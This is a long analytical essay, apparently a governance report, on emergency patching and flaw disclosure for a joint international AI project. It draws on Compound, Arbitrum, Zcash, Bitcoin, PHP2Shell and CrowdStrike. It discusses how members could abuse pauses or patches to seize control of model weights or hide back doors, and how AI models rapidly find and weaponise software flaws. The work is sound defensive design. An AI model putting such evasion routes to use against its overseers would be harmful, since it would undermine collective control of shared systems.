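### A week's wait to stop a mistake at Compound

People use Compound to lend and borrow cryptocurrencies, and it rewards lenders and borrowers with COMP, a token that also gives its holders votes. Its developer, Compound Labs, had given up the power to change the code alone. Every change had to go through a review, a vote and a timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that these steps existed partly to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. Together they took about seven days.

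Compound's Proposal 62 set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and fixed an older bug that had kept some markets from paying rewards. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* dates the proposal to 21 September 2021. Token holders approved it by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September. Neither the reviewers nor the voters had caught a serious mistake in the new code.

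The contract kept a running counter for each market and paid users according to how far the counter had risen since their last claim. For some users in six markets, the new code measured the rise from zero instead of from the counter's true starting value, which was very large, so it credited them with far too much COMP. That evening Compound Labs said deposits and loans were safe, as The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported. But nobody could stop the reward payments.

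Within hours, a community member known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off the rewards until someone found a lasting solution. The proposal required new code, so it had to go through the same process as any other change. It won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs that relied on claiming COMP.

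Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those programs. It passed on 7 October with no votes against, but CoinMarketCap noted that it would take another two days to take effect. Compound (2021) dates the execution to 8 October, slightly earlier than that wait implies. Either way, the bug remained for more than a week after it became public.

The delay also increased the amount at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, first thought the error could pay out at most 280,000 COMP, then worth $92.6 million. That maximum later rose to 490,000 COMP. ForkLog reported that someone had moved more tokens into the faulty contract in early October, while the repair was still going through the process. By 3 October, users had taken 354,000 COMP and returned 117,000.

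In mid-October, Compound counted 163,000 COMP that users had taken and returned, 130,000 that nobody had claimed and about 200,000 still missing. The missing tokens were worth roughly $62 million at early October prices. The often-quoted $162 million is the value of everything that was at risk, not the amount lost.

Compound recovered tokens because their holders chose to return them. Leshner offered holders 10% to do so and threatened to report any unreturned tokens to the tax authorities as income, which angered many users. A government that had copied model weights could promise to delete its copy, but nobody could check that it had.

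In mid-October, Compound's members were voting on Proposal 65, which would remove the excess from users' accounts and record what others owed. They also discussed stricter code review, better simulation of changes before a vote, and a way for the community to reverse a faulty proposal.

A rollback would have suited this case well, because the old code had only a minor bug. It would not help with a flaw that has been in the software since the first version. AI chips with rollback protection reject earlier firmware, so members would also have to sign the old code again under a new version number.

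### Twelve people who can change Arbitrum's code

Arbitrum's ordinary process is even slower than Compound's. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, a software change normally takes at least 42 days, or 49 with the recommended week of discussion beforehand. At least 18 of those days come after the vote, so that users who object can withdraw their money before the change takes effect. A founder of a joint AI project would have no comparable exit, because it could not take its share of a model and leave.

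To deal with emergencies, the constitution gives signing keys to a Security Council of 12 people, and offers three routes for changing the software:

| Route | Who approves | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | Token holders | 42 days |
| Routine council action | Nine of 12 council members | About 18 days |
| Emergency council action | Nine of 12 council members | None |

Routine council actions skip the discussion and the votes but keep the waiting periods. They once needed seven signatures, and OpenZeppelin's *Constitutional AIP* reviewed the change that raised the number to nine. Emergency actions skip the waiting periods as well. The constitution allows them only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in one of the DAO's networks. But the nine people who sign the change also decide whether there is an emergency, and the code cannot check their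 judgement.

Token holders elect half of the council each year. A candidate needs support from at least 0.1% of the tokens that can vote and must pass legal checks by the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network. The final vote lasts three weeks, and votes cast during the last two count for steadily less. In August 2026 the DAO extended terms from one year to two, starting with the members elected that March, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*. The constitution recommends that no organisation hold more than three seats, because four members could block any action by refusing it.

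Token holders can remove a member early if enough of them vote and five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour. Nine council members can also remove a colleague. Removal works well against one bad member but is a poor defence against nine acting together. The DAO could abolish the council or its emergency powers, but that would take at least six weeks, and the nine could change the voting software in the meantime.

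After an emergency action, the council must publish a full report on what it did and why. It does not have to ask the token holders to approve the change.

### Five uses of the emergency power

The council used this power at least five times between September 2024 and October 2026.

| Date | Reason | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Two flaws that could have halted the network | 7 days from notice |
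| October 2025 | A bug that could have made the network's computers disagree | 2 hours 7 minutes from notice |
| April 2026 | Theft from KelpDAO | A few days at most from the theft |
| May 2026 | A flaw that could have disabled the DAO's power to change the software | 66 hours from notice |
| October 2026 | Theft from Binance | About a day at most from the theft |

The 2024 repair took longest because it involved a new version of the whole network's software. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) explains that members received the code and an outside audit three days after the first warning. Enough of them had signed by the following evening, but they waited another three days so that the people running the network's computers could install the new version. Meanwhile, the council had a pause ready that would have stopped only the kind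 of program affected by the flaws, but it never needed to use it.

In October 2025 the council only had to change one setting. It did so without an outside audit, and 11 of its 12 members were available to join an emergency call, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025).

The flaw in May 2026 threatened collective control directly, because it could have let anyone cut off the route by which approved changes reach the core software. The council had some time to act, since an attack would have had to wait in a queue for seven days and the council could have restored the route afterwards. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reported that the members blocked the one message that would have carried out the attack and left the proper repair to a later upgrade.

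The other two actions repaired nothing. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a separate cryptocurrency service, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. The council changed a core contract so it could move 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, without the thieves' key, then restored the original code. The Foundation's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the freeze to late evening on 21 April, US Eastern time. But The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared almost 23 hours earlier, so the freeze must have happened on the 20th.

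The council used the same method after hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. It froze 8,426 ETH and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens, together worth about $30 million. Nine of the 12 members approved, according to *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026).

Releasing frozen money has been much slower than freezing it, because it requires a vote of the DAO. Goverland estimates 49 days for the KelpDAO money, and Binance expected about as long for its own, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). On 2 December, two days before voting was due to close, the Binance proposal passed the minimum of 150 million votes in favour. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) adds that the money cannot move until at least 18 days after voting closes.

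The KelpDAO theft was linked to North Korean hackers, and a lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served a restraining notice on the DAO. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP* explained that a US court later let the DAO send the money to Aave LLC, which would hold it while the case continued. Binance has offered council members unlimited protection against legal claims arising from the release of its money. A treaty for a joint AI project would need to give similar protection to the people who sign an emergency change, or fear of lawsuits could make them hesitate.

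### Whether such a power defeats collective control

Many people on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the April freeze. They argued that the council's powers were public knowledge and that the thieves would have moved the money before any vote could finish. Others approved of the result but worried about the precedent. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council could use the same method against any address. Several asked for published rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to, since law enforcement had apparently been involved.

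The constitution lets nine council members make any change to the software in an emergency. One contributor praised the council for acting within a narrow authority, but only its action was narrow. Brooks made a similar criticism after the second freeze.

The critics have the better argument about the power itself. People justify it mainly by the need for quick repairs, but it has also become a way to seize property, without any vote to extend it. Neither theft broke Arbitrum's own software, so both freezes stretched the constitution's definition of a security emergency. The council did act openly, restore the code and leave the final decision about the money to the token holders.

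Members of an AI project should expect similar pressure. If six founders could install any code they called urgent, they could use an emergency to cut a rival off from the model or decrypt the weights for a purpose the others had rejected. Publishing a report afterwards would not undo either action.

### Separating the pause from the patch

Emergency procedures often combine the powers to pause a system, patch its code and make the patch permanent. Arbitrum's council can do all three with nine signatures, because its changes stay in force unless someone reverses them. Compound's token holders needed a week even to pause the rewards.

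A joint AI project could require a different number of signatures for each kind of action. In a project with seven members, for example, any two could pause the system for three days, and any five could install an emergency patch. A larger majority, or the governments' usual procedure for major decisions, would then have to ratify the patch within a month.

A pause can safely need fewer signatures than a patch because it gives the people who call it no new powers. They cannot use it to decrypt weights, install code or run a forbidden job, and if the pause was unnecessary, everyone loses a few days of work and then resumes where they left off. But two members with the power to patch could install a version that only they controlled, and the others could lose the model.

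This holds only if the members agree in advance on exactly what a pause does. A pause might stop new decryptions and running jobs but leave the logs, cameras and physical power switches on. The members would also need to test it with every program that depends on the system. Compound's Proposal 63 would have broken several programs that depended on Compound, because its author wrote it within hours of discovering the bug.

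ENS, a blockchain project that gives readable names to blockchain addresses, has adopted a similar separation. Its security council can cancel dangerous proposals but, according to ENS DAO, cannot propose or amend anything. Anyone can end the council's power after two years, a limit that alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, proposed and the DAO approved. If the council fell into the wrong hands, it could obstruct the DAO but could not rewrite its software.

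### How repeated pauses become coercion

Two members that wanted a larger share of the computing power could still obstruct the project by pausing the system, letting it restart, and pausing it again until the others gave in. The pauses would hurt hospitals and companies that relied on the project's models. Each time, the two members could claim that they had heard of a new flaw, and the others could not easily tell whether this was true, because evidence of a real flaw has to stay secret at first.

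The project could limit how often members may call a pause, but it would have to choose the limit carefully. Suppose each pair of members may call one three-day pause every quarter. Seven members can form 21 pairs, enough to stop the system for 63 days out of about 91. Three members could form three pairs and stop it for nine days. If each member may instead join only one pause a quarter, three members can stop the system for three days, and all seven for at most nine.

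That stricter limit could leave a member unable to respond to a second flaw in the same quarter. The project could restore the member's right to pause if a technical review confirmed that the first alarm was real. It could also require the two signatures to come from members that don't belong to the same alliance, which would make it harder for one bloc to abuse a pause.

An extension should need more signatures than the original pause, perhaps five of the seven. Otherwise, two members could extend a three-day pause to three months. But if five must sign, any three members can force the system to restart by refusing, even if the flaw is still open and one of them is exploiting it. The expiry dates proposed for AI chip firmware raise the same problem.

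### Ratifying a patch after the event

Ratification lets the members apply an urgent patch before they finish debating it. Five members might quickly accept a temporary patch that they would want to study for weeks before making it permanent. If the patch lapses unless the members ratify it, those who wrote it have a reason to explain it properly and leave out anything extra.

Deciding what should replace an unratified patch is harder. Going back to the old code would reopen a flaw that every member now understands. Pausing the system would be safer, but any group large enough to block ratification could then threaten a shutdown. A compromise would keep the emergency patch until the members agree on a different repair, and limit what an emergency patch may do.

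The restriction could be that an emergency patch may only make the software refuse more. The Arbitrum council's change in May 2026 is a good model, because it made the software reject one message and changed nothing else. Such a patch could not decrypt the weights without the usual signatures. It could still hurt a single member by refusing jobs that only that member runs, so it would still need ratification. Some flaws would need a larger repair, as in September 2024, and for those the members might have to stay paused until more of them had signed.

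### How many keys will be available

The right number of signatures depends partly on how many signers anyone can reach in a hurry. If n members each respond in time with probability p, independently of one another, the chance of getting at least k signatures is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. The table gives the results for seven members who can each be reached 90% of the time. A member that withholds its signature counts as unavailable.

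| Signatures needed | Everyone willing | One member withholds | Two withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a pause) | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.9% |
| 5 (a patch) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 59.0% |
| 6 | 85.0% | 53.1% | 0% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 47.8% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring every signature fails more than half the time, even if nobody objects. If only five signatures are required, a single hoarding state can no longer veto the patch, but its refusal to sign raises the chance of failure from about one in 39 to one in nine. The two signatures required for a pause are almost always available.

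Arbitrum's experience suggests that a 90% chance of each member being available is reasonable for technical specialists. In October 2025, 11 of its 12 members (92%) were available, though that is only one occasion. At 90%, at least nine of 12 members would be available to sign 97.4% of the time, the same as for five of seven. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* says members are expected to be spread across time zones and to take part in drills, which should help. Governments would probably respond more slowly, since an official who answers the phone at night may still need a minister's permission to sign.

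We can also learn little from the council about members that withhold on purpose. Its members include several security companies and researchers, whose reputations would all suffer if the network failed. No member is known to have tried to block the action or keep a flaw open in any of the five emergencies. Members also worked from changes that the Foundation's contributors had prepared, whereas rival governments might argue about who should write the patch.

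The assumption of independence is even weaker. Even on blockchains, some signers serve more than one network. The Arbitrum Foundation noted that Gauntlet, a company elected to its council, also sat on the councils of two other networks, Scroll and Polygon. If all three networks were attacked at once, Gauntlet would have to divide its attention among them.

A political crisis could lead several states to withhold their signatures at once. If three of the seven members are allies and all refuse to sign in one emergency out of 20, the overall chance of getting five signatures falls from 97.4% to 92.6%, so patches fail to get approved almost three times as often. The real effect could be larger, because a state is most likely to use a secret flaw during a crisis, when its allies are also most likely to stand by it.

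In such a crisis the other four members could not patch the software, but they would still have a 99.6% chance of getting the two signatures for a pause. After three days the three allies could refuse to extend it. The members would need to decide beforehand whether the system then restarts with a flaw everyone knows about or stays off until they agree.

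## Repairing a flaw without revealing it, in Zcash and in PHP

Before a government signs an emergency patch, it will want to know what the patch repairs. From a good explanation, it would also learn how to attack every machine that has not yet installed the patch. But without one, it cannot tell a repair from a back door, a hidden way in added on purpose. Showing the code without explaining it does little to hide the flaw, because the changed lines point to it.

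Software developers have faced milder forms of this problem. In 2018 the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash hid a repair inside a larger upgrade, and Bitcoin's developers gave a true but less important reason for their own repair. In 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, confidentially told about 100 organisations of a flaw so that everybody could patch on the same day.

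### Four people and a planned upgrade

Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, lets people pay each other without revealing the sender, the recipient or the amount. Because the amounts are hidden, the network's computers cannot check the sums directly. Each private payment instead carries a zero-knowledge proof, a short string of numbers that shows the sums add up and reveals nothing else.

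On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, discovered a mistake in the published proof method that Zcash used. The method relied on public numbers that a group of people had generated before the launch. Their procedure also produced extra numbers that honest users never needed. A cheat could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into a convincing proof of another, and so create coins from nothing that would have looked exactly like real ones.

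Gabizon told a colleague, who confirmed the flaw, and the two of them told the company's chief executive and technical head. By the company's account, nobody else knew for the next eight months. The extra numbers were in a long transcript of the 2016 procedure that anyone could download. The company took the transcript offline and claimed that someone had deleted it by accident. It later admitted that this was a cover story.

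The company was already preparing an upgrade called Sapling, whose new proof method would make private payments much faster and did not have the flaw. Because Sapling replaced the whole proof system, anyone comparing the old code with the new would not find a small correction that pointed to the flaw. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018, when every computer on the network had to switch at the same point in the ledger. In November the company told Horizen and Komodo, two other cryptocurrencies that used the flawed method. It told the public on 5 February 2019, 100 days after the repair.

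The company had found no sign of counterfeiting and thought it unlikely, because discovering the flaw took rare skill, but could not rule it out. Suppose people have put 1,000 coins into private addresses, and a cheat creates 200 more there and moves them to public ones. Observers see 1,000 coins go in and 200 come out, which looks normal. They can detect the fraud only after the honest owners have withdrawn 800 coins and try to withdraw another. If enough owners lose their keys or keep saving, that may never happen. Members of a joint AI project who repaired a flaw that exposed model weights would find it even harder to tell whether anyone had used it, because a thief never has to bring a copied model into the open.

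The secrecy worked, and it is hard to see how openness could have worked. But people bought and sold Zcash for 11 months without knowing that the supply might include counterfeit coins. The four insiders could have made coins for themselves, and everyone else had to trust that they had not. Horizen and Komodo also remained exposed after Zcash was safe.

### Bitcoin's lesser reason

Bitcoin's developers had much less time. On 17 September 2018 an anonymous person reported a bug that could crash other people's computers on the network. Within three hours a developer, Matt Corallo, realised it could also let someone spend the same coins twice in a single payment, which would create new money.

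The developers published a repair that night and described it only as a fix for the crash. The crash was real, and serious enough to persuade many people to upgrade. The developers also timestamped the hash of a test demonstrating the worse flaw. A joint project could use sealed commitments like this one to date its reports. On 20 September somebody posted the full story on a public forum, and the developers confirmed it the same day. They believed that more than half of the network's computing power had already upgraded.

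Bitcoin's payments are public, so anyone could check that nobody had used the flaw there. An attacker used it against Pigeoncoin, a small currency that had copied Bitcoin's code and not yet patched it.

The partial explanation was true and stood for only about three days, but it could still have misled people. An operator who could tolerate an occasional crash might have waited a week to upgrade, but would have upgraded sooner if the developers had mentioned the counterfeiting. In a joint project, members would also consider a flaw's severity when deciding whether to pause the system. A member told only about a crash might vote to keep the system running while the model weights were exposed.

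### Consent to a procedure

The people who installed Sapling agreed to the code without knowing one of the main reasons for it. Most would surely have wanted the repair. But governments would join an AI project partly to stop anyone from changing the software without their informed agreement, and four engineers at one company, perhaps an American one, could not give that agreement for them.

Members could agree in advance, perhaps in the treaty, that any release may contain a security repair whose explanation will come later. A government that signs such a release knows it hasn't been told everything and has accepted that. This rule would allow a repair like the one in Sapling, but not the story about the deleted transcript, which invented a reason instead of leaving one out. It would also rule out an official description that makes a dangerous flaw sound minor.

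Frequent silence about repairs can weaken review, even when the silence is honest. A government that has signed five releases and learned their real purpose later may not look hard at a sixth, and a member could then add a change that favours itself unnoticed. AI also makes repairs harder to hide. In 2018 a rival would have needed scarce experts to search a large upgrade for a concealed fix, but it can now have a model examine every changed line.

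### PHP's two lost years

PHP runs about 70% of websites, by common estimates. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. If PHP ran out of memory at certain moments, it could leave internal data half-finished and later treat it as valid.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. The security team worked out several repairs, but each would have broken older programs, created a new way to crash servers, or forced changes on many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair. It also had no proof that anyone could exploit the flaw. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the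 delay "a structural failure" and said the team is moving to majority decisions.

Nobody on that team is known to have wanted the flaw left open. A joint AI project that required unanimity could therefore stall in the same way without any hostile veto, because each possible repair hurt a different member. Compromise would also be harder if only a few members understood the flaw well enough to see why a repair was worth its drawbacks.

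The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, using the GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to Calif's *php2shell*, the company expected to find nothing critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. It found the flaw within days, after asking questions inspired by a related discovery from 2004. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif, and another security company, Wiz, found both flaws independently.

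Human skill in asking questions evidently still mattered, but AI greatly reduced the work that followed. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell* that Wiz used frontier models to adapt working exploits to several web applications within hours. Building such an exploit had previously been at the edge of what human researchers could do.

### Seventy-one days of secrecy

The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which have to package each fix. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the PHP team also helped adapt the fix for old versions it no longer supports. Companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters that could block attacks on unpatched websites. Both the distributors and these companies needed some information before it became public.

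The group planned to release everything on 22 October. The leak times below come from *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The times for Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, come from *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The date of the first attempted attacks comes from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
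|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory problem |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
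| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard releases patched software |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day early |

The secret held for about two months and then leaked out in less than a week. The known slips in the PHP case came from trusted insiders, including one of the companies that had found the flaws. Microsoft's early-warning programme had raised a different fear, that companies with ties to a state would pass secrets on.

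The hint of 16 October is the most worrying step. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company heard only that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw that night with its own tools and a simple request to an AI model. Earlier AI audits had missed it. Chainguard seems to have succeeded because it knew there was something to find, though a single case cannot show how much was luck.

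If a joint project tells all members at once how serious a flaw is but withholds the details, the announcement itself is a hint, and a member with a strong model might work out the details overnight. The project should therefore send such a notice only after it has started to pause the system.

### Who may end an embargo

Chainguard, like other distributors, received the patch early on the understanding that it would wait to release it. It published its fixed version more than six hours before the others, and anyone could compare that version with the old one. Lorenc said Chainguard released early because the flaw had been easy to find, much about it was already public, and other security companies had confirmed attacks. Lorenc also said the group's guidelines allowed an early release once there was evidence of attacks.

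Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working exploit. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard warned the group. Barnes agrees with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. An attempt is weaker evidence than a success, but it suggests that someone outside the group already knew something about the flaws. By the time Chainguard acted, the catalogue numbers had been public for nearly 17 hours, and the embargo was probably protecting less than the foundation thought. Still, one vendor should not have ended the embargo for everyone while close to 100 were keeping to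 it.

A joint project's software would prevent some of this, because no member could release a patch without the required signatures. Once the others had signed, though, a member might install the patch on its own machines first, study it, and attack members that had not yet installed it. The members would need to agree beforehand on what ends an embargo. They might require two laboratories from different alliances to reproduce a working attack, or treat any sign that an outsider knows about the flaw as enough to start a pause.

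### What happened after the patches

Many website owners took their sites offline in anticipation of the patches, as Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, counted hundreds of sites that companies and governments took offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. Owners could pause their sites without understanding the flaw.

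Arghire reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses that appeared to run PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of them using versions the project no longer supports. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

How much damage followed is less clear. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that no mass exploitation was known. In early November, Ferreira (2026) wrote in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* of an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Some of the alarm was false. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, found that several exploits shown on social media worked only against a specially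 altered version of PHP.

If the damage turns out to be small, that won't settle whether the secrecy was worthwhile. The filters, the early packaging and the closed websites may all have prevented attacks, and we can't know what would have happened in October without them.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the patches, OpenAI proposed a standard process for flaws that affect many products at once (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

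| Stage | Who joins | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it |
| 2 | Organisations that need a head start | Adapt the fix for older versions, test other protections and write filters |
| 3 | Governments | Help with the response |
| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare for the release |
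| 5 | The public | Install the patch with published guidance |

Zorz lists three tests for early access: whether an organisation helps protect others, how much time it would need to prepare, and whether it can keep the details safe. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, each receives only what its job requires, and the maintainers make the final decision. The group reconsiders its timetable if the flaw leaks, someone exploits it, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

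Telling organisations in stages greatly reduces the chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation that knows the secret has one chance in 2,000 of leaking it each day. If 100 organisations know throughout a 70-day embargo, a leak is 97% likely. If ten know from the start and the other 90 are told ten days before the end, the chance falls to 55%. Telling the 90 only two days before the end would lower it to 36% but leave them little time to prepare. PHP's distributors were still packaging the fix when the secret leaked, so the foundation did not release the fix at once.

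The tests suit companies that want their customers to be safe, but they omit whether the recipient would gain from using the flaw. An intelligence agency may have a protective role, need time to act and keep secrets well, yet still be the body that other states would least want to tell. A joint project would need to add the question of gain as a fourth test, and the answer could be yes for most of the founders in Forethought's draft.

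The third stage would also cause trouble. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners briefed the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners before more people were told. If an American company found a flaw in software that nine states shared, and followed the same order, the US government could learn of it before the Japanese or German government. Letting the maintainers decide whom to tell might not prevent that, because OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company, in certain circumstances, to tell suitable third parties without the maintainer's consent. The founders would need a contract requiring any outside auditor to send every report to the project first.

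OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems that they own but can no longer control. In a joint project, if one member vetoed a patch, the others could use the flaw to break into its chips and install the patch anyway. But they could install anything else the same way, and every member could then claim that it was hoarding exploits to make repairs.

### A warning about encryption without a reason

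In early December 2026, governments asked for action on a flaw without explaining it. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), American officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptographic methods because of unpublished discoveries about those now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from the research Anthropic had just published on newer, lattice-based methods.

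The warning reveals little because the switch was already under way. Like the Sapling upgrade, it provides a reason to change everything without identifying the weak part. But an organisation that does not know the specific reason cannot judge how much to spend or what to replace first, and has to trust governments that may want to use the weakness themselves.

Since the discoveries are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether they affect digital signatures. If they do, anyone able to forge one government's signature on an update to the shared enforcement software could probably forge six, so a six-of-nine rule would offer no protection. To change the signature scheme, the members would need one last update signed under the old scheme, and they would have to finish the change before anybody could forge signatures under it. If the chip maker had built the signature check into the hardware,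 the members would have to replace the chips.

The members could prepare by requiring every approver to sign each update with two signature schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. One could be a hash-based scheme, which stays secure as long as its hash function does. The chips should include both checks from the start, because if the second were added in a later update, only the first would protect that update.

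Unequal knowledge would remain a problem. If the United States and Britain knew of a weakness and the other seven founders did not, they might be able to forge the others' approvals while asking them to accept a change of signature scheme on trust. The treaty could require any member that urges such a change to explain its reasons to a few experts from other member states, even if it tells nobody else.

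### Signing with limited knowledge

Such a panel could examine ordinary flaws too. Each founder would clear several experts in advance, and for each flaw the project would draw three from founders in different alliances. These three would examine the flaw and the patch, then certify that the flaw is real and that the patch fixes it and does nothing else. The other founders would rely on that certification when they signed the patch's hash. If each expert had a 3% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be 9%, compared with 24% if nine governments each posed the same risk.

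An expert on the panel might still immediately tell an intelligence agency about the flaw. To prevent this, the project could isolate the panel until the repair is in place. South Korea does the same with the people who write its university entrance exam, isolating them until students have taken it. Isolation seems bearable for a repair that takes ten days, but PHP's took 71.

Founders without an expert on the panel would also have to approve code they had not read, which is a lot to ask. Something like the information barriers used in nuclear inspections could reduce this problem. Each founder would load its own reviewing program, probably an AI model, onto an isolated machine. The program would study the flaw and the patch, show a green or red light, and then erase everything. Each government would have the patch checked by a tool it chose, while learning almost nothing about the flaw.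 The founders would have to trust the machine as much as inspectors trust a nuclear information barrier, and a cleverly written patch might fool the program, so this could support a human panel but should not replace it yet.

Temporary protections can allow time for either kind of review, as long as they do not point to the flaw. Anyone who can read a filter that blocks one peculiar request can see what to try. Switching off a large part of the system reveals much less. If the fault were in the code that counts signatures, the project could suspend all decryption for a week without giving the reason. Chainguard's experience suggests that the restriction would have to be very broad, since even the name of a program as large as PHP was apparently enough of a hint. A full pause is the broadest protection, provided the flaw does not let someone bypass it.

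Explaining a flaw would be less dangerous if every site installed the patch at the same time, because a flaw is of little use once no machine has it. This isn't possible across the internet's millions of independent servers, but it might be for a project with a few data centres. The secretariat could send every site an encrypted copy of the signed patch, pause the system, and then release the decryption key to everyone at once. The sites would install the patch within hours and use remote attestation to prove they had done so before the system restarted. A member could read the patch as soon as it had the key, but every other machine would stay paused until it was patched. This works best if the panel has already approved the code, because the pause then lasts only as long as the installation.

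Full disclosure by a fixed date would let the other founders check the panel's work afterwards. When the members sign, the panel would give each of them a hash of its complete explanation. Thirty days after the patch takes effect, the panel would release the explanation, and every founder could confirm that the text had not changed and compare it with the code. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) to keep details private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. A joint project would also need a final deadline for disclosure, in case a repair stalled as PHP's first one did.

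If the repair isn't ready by the outer limit, the project should stop the affected machines and then tell everyone. If the flaw is in the silicon, the machines could have to stay off until someone replaces the chips. The members would lose computing power, but no government would have to keep running a system that a few people knew to be broken.

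## When the fast update is the fault, and CrowdStrike in 2024

Fewer signatures and lighter review make an emergency repair quicker, but they also let more mistakes through. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software, and the computers began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), one member cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

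No attacker caused the CrowdStrike failure in 2024, and the company didn't need anyone else's approval to send the faulty update. A joint AI project would have more people checking each release, but they could easily make the same mistakes.

### A file that skipped the slow route

CrowdStrike sent its customers two kinds of update. The first was new code for the sensor, the program that watches a computer for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested new code extensively and then released it in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

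The second kind, called rapid response content, told the sensor which patterns of behaviour to look for. These files held settings and no code. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates a day. A program called the Content Validator checked each one, and then it went to all customers at once. The company had good reason to hurry because attackers keep changing their methods.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this feature. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every file had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

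One of the patterns sent on 19 July required something specific in field 21. The sensor's list had only 20 values, so it read past the end and tried to use the data there as a memory address. In an ordinary program, this error usually crashes only that program. But this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

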